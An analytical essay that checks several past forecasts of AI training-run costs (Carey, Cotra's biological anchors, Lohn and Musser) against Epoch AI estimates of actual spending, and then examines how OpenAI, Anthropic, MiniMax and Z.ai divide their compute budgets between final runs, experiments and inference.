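GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, was far below the trend. Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.1×10^23 for GPT-3, a little under twice as much. The trend would have produced nine doublings in the 31 months between the two models, so a run on the trend line would have used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million, so that run would have cost roughly $600 million, or about 3 percent of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could spend.

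The trend may have looked faster than it was because OpenAI's data ended on an unusually high point. DeepMind put far more compute into its Go programs than other developers were putting into their models. The amount of compute used to train AlphaGo Zero is also uncertain. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of the figure Carey quoted. That estimate is questionable too, because combined with Epoch AI's cost estimate of $600,000, it would make AlphaGo Zero about 30 times as expensive per operation as GNMT, a Google translation system from a year earlier.

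The slowdown appears even when AlphaGo Zero is excluded. OpenAI and Epoch AI agree closely on the compute used for AlexNet and GNMT. Compute grew 14,000-fold from AlexNet in September 2012 to GNMT in September 2016, or about 11-fold a year. From GNMT to GPT-3, it grew only 2.9-fold a year. By this measure, the fast growth had ended well over a year before OpenAI wrote about it.

Training compute kept growing. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that it had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, and concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's paper had overstated the pace by roughly a factor of two. Epoch AI puts average growth since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year.

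One likely reason for the slowdown is that the early growth was cheap. Until 2014, most models in OpenAI's data used one to eight GPUs, and over the next two years large projects used 10 to 100. A lab could pay for that from its ordinary equipment budget. Once a run costs millions of dollars, each further tenfold increase needs approval from someone who expects a return, and in 2018 there was little evidence that a $100 million model would earn its cost back. If this is right, the trend slowed because companies were unwilling to spend more, even though they could have raised far more than they spent.

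### How the forecast compares with what happened

The table starts from Carey's $10 million in July 2018 and continues at his two growth rates. The last column gives Epoch AI's cost estimate for the most expensive known run at each date.

| Date | Cost if the trend had continued | Most expensive known run |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $110 million to $190 million | $4 million (OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2) |
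| November 2022 | $14 billion to $77 billion | $5 million (GPT-3.5) |
| March 2023 | $23 billion to $140 billion | $40 million (GPT-4) |
| July 2025 | $1.1 trillion to $16 trillion | $490 million (Grok 4) |

Carey's figure includes the experiments before the final run and the estimates in the last column don't, but that explains only a small part of the difference. On the original trend, a run would have reached the private ceiling of $20 billion, the most Carey thought a company could spend on a single experiment, between April 2022 and February 2023. The record at that time was $4 million to $5 million, at least 4,000 times lower. Upfront costs were also well below the ceiling. Epoch AI lists Frontier, a US government machine, as the most expensive supercomputer in June 2022, with a reported cost of $200 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling.

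Carey was therefore right that the trend would end within 10 years, but neither of his ceilings ended it. An upper bound can rule out claims that a trend will last longer, as Carey's did with Brockman's claim of five years. It does not show which earlier date is likely, so Carey's bound is as consistent with an end in 2018 as with one in 2022.

Once growth slowed, spending no longer had to stop growing in 2022 or 2024. Replacing the 3.5-month doubling time with six months, and the $10 million estimate with Epoch AI's $600,000, moves the date of reaching the private ceiling to between 2027 and 2031. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, they pass $20 billion in late 2029, within the same range. So the method was sound, and most of the error came from using a growth rate that had already stopped applying.

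### Carey's private ceiling in 2026

The $20 billion ceiling now looks low. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent, up to $205 billion. Microsoft expects about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. The smallest of these budgets is more than four times Carey's ceiling.

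These figures aren't directly comparable with Carey's. He used research and development budgets, which include a lot of salaries, while capital expenditure pays for data centres that will serve customers for years. An AI lab's spending on computing is a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, which didn't exist in 2018, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends Carey's $20 billion about every six months, although that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

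The upfront cost of a single site may also have passed the ceiling. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has roughly doubled since the middle of 2024. If that halves the cost of an H100's worth of computing from the $40,000 assumed earlier, which included servers and network, to $20,000, then Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, cost about $30 billion.

Raising the ceiling from $20 billion to Amazon's $220 billion would have made little difference to Carey's forecast. With costs growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, they would reach the 11-fold higher ceiling only about 14 to 17 months later. A higher ceiling makes more difference at the slower growth of recent years, especially if it keeps rising. An increase from $20 billion to $220 billion in eight years is about 1.35-fold a year. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million,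 it reaches a fixed $20 billion ceiling in a little over four years. It takes more than ten years to reach a ceiling that starts at $220 billion and rises 1.35-fold a year. This longer estimate assumes that a company would put its whole capital budget into one model.

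## The 2020 forecast: Ajeya Cotra's path of rising willingness to spend

Two years after Carey, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy used the same limit of 1 percent of GDP, but expected training costs to take almost two decades longer to reach it. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

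Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest estimate had a median of 10^28 FLOP and was based on the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. The highest was 10^41 FLOP, based on all of evolution since the first neurons. The largest published runs of the time used a little over 10^23 FLOP, so she also had to forecast how quickly compute would get cheaper, how quickly algorithms would improve, and how much a developer would spend on one run.

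### From $1 million to 1 percent of GDP

Cotra started from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. She estimated that it cost about $1 million to train, and that companies had probably already trained unreleased models for $2 million to $8 million. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. She assumed a $1 billion run for 2025.

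Going from $1 million to $1 billion in five years takes ten doublings, or one every six months. Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasons for thinking this possible. This pace matched her understanding of recent growth in spending, and companies such as Google had the money. She also thought that excitement about deep learning would lead several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that earned little, if the research results were promising. Her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million.

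For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from 2040. She imagined a company that had already paid for a $1 billion run and saw a chance to train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash. The largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion each, and she thought one might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for such a project. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project by 2040. Staff, data and experiments might make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, so she put the final run at $100 billion.

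A hundredfold increase in 15 years is one doubling every 2.26 years. Cotra rounded this to about two years, and Epoch AI gives the same figure in its summary of her report. Hadshar, whose article Cotra reviewed, lists 2.5 years as the input to the model. After 15 years of growth, the 2040 run costs $181 billion if spending doubles every two years and $64 billion if it doubles every 2.5 years.

Cotra capped spending on a run at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country, a share she chose by looking at the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She assumed this GDP would grow 3 percent a year, close to the recent US average. The table starts from a US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 and gives all amounts in billions of 2020 dollars.

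| Year | Largest run, doubling every 2 years | Largest run, doubling every 2.5 years | Cap (1 percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 243 |
| 2027 | 2 | 1.7 | 258 |
| 2029 | 4 | 3.0 | 274 |
| 2031 | 8 | 5.3 | 291 |
| 2033 | 16 | 9.2 | 308 |
| 2035 | 32 | 16 | 327 |
| 2037 | 64 | 28 | 347 |
| 2039 | 128 | 49 | 368 |
| 2041 | 256 | 84 | 391 |
| 2043 | 414 (at the cap) | 147 | 414 |
| 2045 | 440 (at the cap) | 256 | 440 |
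| 2047 | 466 (at the cap) | 446 | 466 |

The cost reaches the cap in 2042 if it doubles every two years, and in 2047 with the longer doubling time. Cotra expected the doublings to slow down, so in her model the cost reaches the cap somewhat later. If the cost instead grew 2.4-fold a year from the same $1 billion, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured for 2016 to 2023, it would reach the cap in 2031.

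### How much of the growth comes from spending

Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The next table uses 3 years for algorithms and the two-year doubling for spending. The last column shows the share of all doublings that comes from spending. For example, if spending doubles ten times while cheaper compute and better algorithms together add fewer than four doublings, spending supplies 73 percent of the growth.

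| Period | Spending | Price-performance | Algorithms | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 1,000-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold | 73 percent |
| 2025 to 2042 | 410-fold | 120-fold | 55-fold | 41 percent |
| Each decade at the cap | 1.3-fold | 16-fold | 10-fold | 5.5 percent |

Without the improvement in algorithms, spending supplies 56 percent of the growth in compute between 2025 and 2042.

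On this path, the run that reaches the spending cap in 2042 uses about 2×10^31 FLOP. With better algorithms, that is equivalent to about 3×10^33 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which is above the medians of three of Cotra's six anchors. If spending had stayed at $1 billion from 2025, the 2042 run would be equivalent to less than 10^31 FLOP, which is above only the lowest median. Her full model gave a probability of about 46 percent that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050.

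In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about several of the inputs to Cotra's model. Their median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their later forecasts implied that the cost would double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put these and their other forecasts into the model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending made the biggest difference.

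Some of the superforecasters argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. One team cited Carey's calculation as a reason to expect less spending, although the trend it was based on had already ended.

The superforecasters' predictions were much too low. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, and OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. Nobody outside the company could have known the cost, which supports Cotra's earlier point that the most expensive run at any time is probably unannounced. The superforecasters' doubling time also implies a record of only $300 million in 2050, which Grok 4 passed in 2025.

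### What the ceiling should be based on

One objection to Cotra's cap was that it should be a share of world output instead of US GDP, because the companies training these models operate worldwide. World output is about four times US GDP. Spending would reach a cap four times as high a little over four years later, in 2046 instead of 2042.

Cotra replied that she had considered using world output, but whenever she switched to it, she wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination would probably be weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP mainly because it offered more historical comparisons. A larger base with a smaller percentage can give the same number of dollars, so the disagreement is about how much of the world's money a single project could gather.

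Cotra also suggested a way to avoid choosing a percentage at all. A forecaster could estimate the surplus that a transformative model would create and the share its owner could keep, and work out what a rational company would invest to get it. She didn't do the calculation, but a simple version would be:

highest sensible cost of the final run = (yearly surplus × owner's share × years of advantage × chance of success) ÷ (project cost ÷ cost of the final run)

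Suppose that world output is $100 trillion and that transformative AI makes it grow 15 percent in a year, the rate the forecasting tournament used to define transformative AI, instead of 3 percent. The surplus is then $12 trillion a year. If the owner keeps 5 percent of it, competitors catch up after two years, and the project has a one in four chance of working, the expected gain is $300 billion. Using Cotra's ratio, in which the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the run, the company could sensibly spend $30 billion to $150 billion on the run.

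Cotra's $100 billion falls inside that range, but this is weak support because the inputs are guesses and the range changes in proportion to each. If the owner could keep only 1 percent of the surplus, the range would be $6 billion to $30 billion.

A ceiling based on surplus can change much faster than one based on GDP. GDP grows by a few percent a year, but after a single impressive model, investors could raise their estimate of the chance of success from one in four to one in two, which would double the ceiling. Disappointing results could halve it just as quickly. Lennart Heim similarly told Fortune (2024) that for anyone to spend 1 percent of GDP on a run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". One percent of US GDP is now about $300 billion, twice the top of the range in the example.

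Developers might also spend sooner and more than Cotra expected. By her figures, Microsoft and Alphabet could each have paid for a $100 billion run out of cash in 2020, twenty years before her path reaches that amount. They lacked a reason to do so, but one could appear quickly, and spending could then rise much faster than her steady doubling every two years. Some of the money might not need to earn a return, since rich founders and companies also fund philanthropy and exploration.

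Cotra agreed that spending could be irrational, but thought companies were more likely to spend too little than too much. Transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, and a company might not be able to raise as much money as the expected profit would justify.

### Later revisions and Tom Davidson's model

Cotra revised several of these assumptions in August 2022 in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She wrote that her forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms had been simple trendlines that she hadn't thought much about. She now expected that if AI products made money, companies would invest more in chips and research than past trends implied.

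The largest numerical change was to the price of compute. She had based her 2020 figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar on an ageing chip, public rental prices, and developers who got only a third of the chip's rated speed. A newer chip did about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of the rated speed. Together these corrections lowered her estimated price of compute to about a tenth of what it had been. In her model, any given amount of effective compute therefore arrives about two and a half years earlier.

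But she thought a $1 billion run by 2025 had become a little less likely after technology shares had fallen sharply. In a comment under the update, she added that the spending boom would be hard to sustain without transformative AI, because she expected that by the 2040s or 2050s developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training. Even so, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, largely because she now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough.

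Cotra credited Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, with working out how spending and research would respond to each other. His 2023 model builds on her framework and covers AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human mental work to doing all of it. Davidson calculates the cost of the largest run by multiplying world output by the share that goes to AI compute and by the share of that compute that goes to a single run. Both shares have upper limits, and they can rise faster once AI is valuable enough for investors to notice. For example, if 1 percent of a $100 trillion world economy went to AI compute and a tenth of that to one run, the run would cost $100 billion.

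Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports an analysis by a critic named Crox, who found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. For spending on the largest run, Cotra assumed 4-fold growth a year from 2020 to 2025, which is higher than the actual rate of 2.9-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, by Epoch AI's cost estimates. Her two-year doubling means growth of 1.4-fold a year, well below the measured 2.4-fold, but she applied it only after 2025.

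### Two scores for the 2025 forecast

The most expensive known run of 2025 was Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million, or about half of the $1 billion Cotra forecast. Her figure is in 2020 dollars, so after inflation the run cost closer to 40 percent of it. That is a good result for a forecast of a thousandfold increase, and the run cost more than her conservative figure of $300 million. Her forecasts for the first two years were less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that no run before GPT-4 cost even $20 million.

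Her compute forecast was even closer. Under her original price assumptions, $1 billion would have bought 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5×10^26. The run cost less than she expected, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute as she had assumed. Her 2022 correction to prices overestimated how much compute a dollar would buy. It implied 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, nearly four times what xAI appears to have got.

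Comparing Cotra's forecast with a lab's total compute spending gives a very different result. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. That implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025, or 17 times the $1 billion Cotra forecast for a single training run. Even a whole project built around a run of that size would have cost only $2 billion to $10 billion by her ratio of project cost to run cost.

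Cotra forecast the cost of one final run, while the $17 billion also paid for experiments, other models and inference. Epoch AI finds that final runs took less than half of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In terms of Davidson's model, the share of the economy spent on AI compute rose faster than Cotra expected, and the share of that compute used for a single run was smaller.

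Cotra's forecast was somewhat too high when measured against the cost of the final run, which is the right test for predicting the size of the largest model. A company's compute budget is more informative about whether money was the limit. OpenAI could have paid for a $1 billion run in 2025, since it would have used about 6 percent of the company's compute spending that year. Cotra's path reaches $1.9 billion by December 2026. That is four times the highest public estimate for any run, but only about 4 percent of OpenAI's expected compute spending for the year.

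## The 2022 forecast: a training run costing more than US GDP by 2026

Cotra expected spending to rise fairly slowly after 2025, but Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, returned to the much steeper trend that Carey had examined in 2018. In *AI and Compute*, they calculated that if that trend continued, by June 2026 a single training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. They wanted to show that the trend had to end well before then.

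Their issue brief takes its growth rate from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which has the same short title. At that rate, training compute doubles every 3.4 months, or grows 11.5-fold a year.

### From $450 million to the whole US economy

Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. They priced compute at Google's cloud rates for the TPU v3, one of the cheapest chips per operation at the time. At its maximum speed, the chip took about 57 hours to complete one petaFLOPS-day, at a cost of about $450.

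GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, at a cost of about $1.65 million. On the trendline, the largest model would have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and just over a million by the end of 2021. A run of that later size would have cost more than $450 million, with the cost doubling every 3.4 months after that.

| Comparison | Cost | When the trendline reaches it |
|---|---|---|
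| National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP (2.2 percent) | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $27 trillion | June 2026 |

The trendline would exhaust the supply of chips even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year and that each lasted three years. By December 2025, a model on the trendline would need every one of those chips for its whole life, at a cost of about $8 trillion. They thought 35 million was probably too high, and it looks far too high. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts shipments of Google's TPUs by Broadcom, their supplier, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, during an AI boom. Even ten times as many chips, though, would have delayed the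 shortage by only a year.

### Why cheaper compute barely changes the date

These dates depend on the price of compute staying constant. Lohn and Musser had some grounds for assuming this, since cloud prices for GPUs had hardly moved for years. Nvidia's 2020 A100 did only 5 percent more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Most of the gains had come from using shorter, less precise numbers, a source of improvement that Lohn and Musser expected to run out soon.

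The forecast also includes scenarios in which compute prices fall. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every four years, the cost of the largest training run passes US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubles every two years, which is close to what has happened since, the cost passes GDP in May 2027. Even doubling every year would delay this only until later in the decade.

The reason is that halving the price of compute cancels exactly one doubling of the trend, and the trend makes up a doubling in 3.4 months. In general:

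delay in months = 3.4 × log₂(factor by which compute gets cheaper)

A tenfold fall in the price of compute would delay the forecast date by 11 months, and a thousandfold fall by less than three years. If the price halves every four years, it will do so only about once between the end of 2021 and the middle of 2026, so the delay can't be much more than a few months.

Errors in the other direction matter just as little. Lohn and Musser assumed that chips run at their maximum speed, but developers typically get 30 to 50 percent of it. They thought $4.6 million was a more realistic cost for GPT-3. Correcting this assumption makes every run two to three times as expensive and moves the dates three to six months earlier. That roughly cancels the delay from slowly falling prices.

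As with Carey's forecast, a higher spending ceiling makes little difference to how long the trend can continue. US GDP is nearly 8,000 times the cost of the National Ignition Facility, but on the trendline, training costs grow by that factor in 44 months.

All of this depends on how fast training costs grow. If they grow 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues measured, they double every nine and a half months, and they would pass US GDP nearly eight years later if compute were a thousand times cheaper.

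### The trend had already failed

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and that it might have broken already. They expected growth to slow rather than stop. They pointed to cost, chip supply, and the difficulty of passing data between thousands of chips without congestion. Progress would then have to come more from better algorithms, more efficient hardware, and models built for particular problems. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which took only a few weeks to train on 16 TPUs.

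Lohn and Musser's own figures show that the slowdown was well under way. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute on the trendline, which put it about nine months behind. Nvidia had calculated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, and even if such a model had come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind. Yet they also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold shortfall.

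The shortfall here is fivefold, not the roughly 300-fold measured from AlphaGo Zero, because Lohn and Musser's line passes far below that model. Extended back to October 2017, the line gives about 40 petaFLOPS-days, compared with Carey's figure of 1,860.

The next table continues their line and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates for later models.

| Model | Compute on the trendline (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Time behind the trendline |
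|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.8×10^24 | 3.1×10^23 | 9 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.7×10^27 | 2×10^25 | 22 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4.9×10^29 | 5×10^26 | 34 months |

Grok 4 used about as much compute as the trendline projected for September 2022. A training run that matched the trendline in July 2025 would have cost about $2.6 trillion at the 2022 price of compute, over 5,000 times the estimated cost of Grok 4.

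Lohn and Musser were right that growth would slow, but most of the slowdown had happened before they wrote. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis dated the slowdown to around 2018 and found that compute in the largest runs had grown 4.2-fold a year since then. Growth of 4- to 5-fold a year from GPT-3 gives 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4 falls in the middle of that range. The record cost of a training run rose 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a rate that funders can sustain for much longer than 11.5-fold a year.

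The brief also contains a much better forecast of GPT-4 than the trendline. Lohn and Musser considered a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used published scaling formulas to estimate that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 took about half that compute, while the trendline was too high by a factor of 84. They also wondered whether GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months after the brief was published.

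Their prediction about algorithms is harder to judge because compute kept growing quickly. They cited research showing that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 25-fold in six years, or 1.7-fold a year, and thought this too slow to make up for a loss of growth in compute. In 2024, Epoch AI still attributed about two thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale.

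Since then, algorithms seem to have become more important. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low training compute of most of 2026's Claude models. The same pattern appears at OpenAI, where GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 versus 149). Lohn and Musser expected developers to rely on better methods because they could no longer afford more compute. Instead, developers found better methods while their compute budgets were growing several-fold a year.

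### What an impossible extrapolation proves

Like Carey's upper bound, the brief's argument is valid but rules out very little. It would hold whether spending stopped growing the next day or kept growing at half the old rate for years.

It is weaker still if the calculation starts from what developers actually paid. Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive known run at the end of 2021 had cost about $4 million, less than a hundredth of the trendline's value. From there, a run in June 2026 would cost about $200 million if costs grew 2.4-fold a year, $2 billion at 4-fold, and $240 billion at 11.5-fold. Even the last figure is far below US GDP, which costs growing at that rate wouldn't pass until the middle of 2028.

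Finding where spending stops requires a bottom-up estimate, and the brief has little on this. Lohn and Musser thought that spending as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson was improbable in the near term, and so far no known run has come close. But they also estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost $2 billion, which they described as a very high price that a nation-state could pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every two and a half weeks. No company has put all of its compute into one run, but by then a private lab could clearly afford a $2 billion run.

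### Lohn's follow-up on diminishing returns

In *Scaling AI* (December 2023), Lohn came closer to the question of willingness to pay by asking how much better a model gets when its developer spends more. He took OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems and converted compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million. A $10 million model would solve about 64 percent of the problems and a $100 million model about 74 percent. Extending the curve gives about 80 percent for $1 billion and 91 percent for $1 trillion. People had already reached 94.4 percent by using GPT-4 more cleverly, and Lohn calculated that matching this through scale alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars.

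The returns look less bad if one counts failures. By Lohn's figures, each tenfold increase in spending, up to $1 trillion, removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures. That can matter a lot in longer jobs. If a job needs ten working programs of this difficulty, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of completing it is 5 percent with the $100 million model, 11 percent with the $1 billion model and 39 percent with the $1 trillion model. Lohn allowed that small improvements might unlock valuable abilities.

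He also pointed out that larger models cost more to run. Under the scaling laws of the time, the cost of each answer grows with roughly the square root of the training cost, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs about 10 times as much to run per answer.

Lohn believed that these costs were already discouraging developers from increasing their spending. He found a clear slowdown in Epoch AI's data on the largest models. The gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and the company claimed not to be training GPT-5. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, people downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMa 25 times as often as the largest.

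This part has held up badly. The slowdown in the data was real, but when Epoch AI repeated the analysis, it found that the slowdown happened around 2018 and that growth was steady afterwards, so the slowdown wasn't evidence of new reluctance in 2023. If the gaps between GPT models had kept doubling, GPT-5 would have arrived in about September 2028, but Epoch AI was already testing GPT-5.6 in September 2026. The download counts were always weak evidence, as Lohn partly acknowledged, because the site didn't have the most capable models, which people were paying OpenAI or its competitors to use.

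The spending figures contradict him most directly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of about 90-fold. His doubts about ever-larger models fit the cost estimates for single training runs better, since no public estimate has passed Grok 4's.

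## OpenAI in 2024: how small a share of the budget one training run took

A lab's compute spending can grow much faster than the cost of its largest training run because most of the money pays for other things. The best-documented example is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute (all the compute it used to develop models) and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, or a tenth of R&D compute spending and 7 percent of total compute spending.

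### How Epoch AI reconstructed the budget

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. According to The Information and The New York Times, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, and recorded $1 billion for research compute, with the full cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI added the two, for a total of $5 billion in R&D compute. Assuming three years instead makes little difference, since the total would be $6 billion and final runs would take 8 percent of it.

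The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. But OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and its heavy losses are consistent with spending more than $6 billion on compute.

For the final runs, Epoch AI counted models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, since a model usually comes out some months after its training. Most of the cost came from GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It based its estimate of the cluster's size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which gives a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with all three inputs at their low ends and $1.2 billion with all three at their high ends, which is still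 less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

The other models cost much less to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP, or $14 million to $70 million at $2 per H100-hour. It assumed that the reasoning models o1 and o3 needed 1 to 30 percent as much compute as the models they were built on.

A bigger uncertainty is that the $500 million covers only released models. If OpenAI trained a large model and never released it, the cost of that run is in the other $4.5 billion, and the largest run could have taken a bigger share of the budget than GPT-4.5 did.

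### The same pattern at other companies

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

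MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The total is also in doubt, because Denain and Wu give MiniMax's R&D compute as $141 million for the year to September 2025, while a separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million for just the last nine months of that year. If the second figure is right, full-year spending was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower.

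These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix errors. If chips did twice as much useful work per hour in final runs as in other R&D, then final runs that took 10 percent of the spending would do 18 percent of the computation.

Epoch AI's breakdown also includes staff. The table shows shares of total operating expenses, including pay in shares.

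| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42 percent | 28 percent | 30 percent, including other costs | (included under staff) |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45 percent | 12 percent | 15 percent | 27 percent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59 percent | 3 percent | 23 percent | 15 percent |

Anthropic's row is the least certain because Epoch AI worked it out from press reports of the company's projections and treated everything below its gross margin as inference. Inference made up an estimated 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, compared with 26 percent of OpenAI's in 2024.

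Anthropic disclosed its own figures in its October 2026 application to sell shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. So the share spent on serving customers seems to have fallen even as Anthropic's sales grew quickly, but different accounting may explain part of the change.

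A month earlier, Anthropic had published a different breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety research, and the share was about 12 percent within the R&D that relied on AI. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability. They also leave out the compute for its safety classifiers, models that check for misuse.

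These percentages don't separate final runs from experiments, so we can infer little from them about how much larger a final run could be. They suggest that cutting safety research would hardly help, since it would free only about 6 percent of R&D compute.

### What the rest of the money buys

Denain and Wu list several other uses of R&D compute: experiments at different scales, synthetic data (training examples that a model generates), basic research, and models that the company never releases. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also count the models that a company's own staff use, such as coding agents. Some chips are idle because they are spares, under repair, or newly arrived.

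Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run when it helps produce a released model, and as other R&D when researchers are testing ways to do it. Reinforcement learning is expensive for the amount of computation involved, because the model has to generate long attempts at each task, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. Denain and Wu's main assumptions are that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in the earlier stages of training. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation costs a little over twice as much in reinforcement learning as in the earlier stages.

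A lab has good reasons not to put all of this money into one run. Experiments cost little compared with the mistakes they prevent. If a lab spends $50 million on tests and finds a change that cuts the compute for a $500 million run by a fifth, it saves $100 million on that run and can use the change again in the next one. OpenAI also does smaller "derisking runs" before a final run to find problems while they are cheap to fix.

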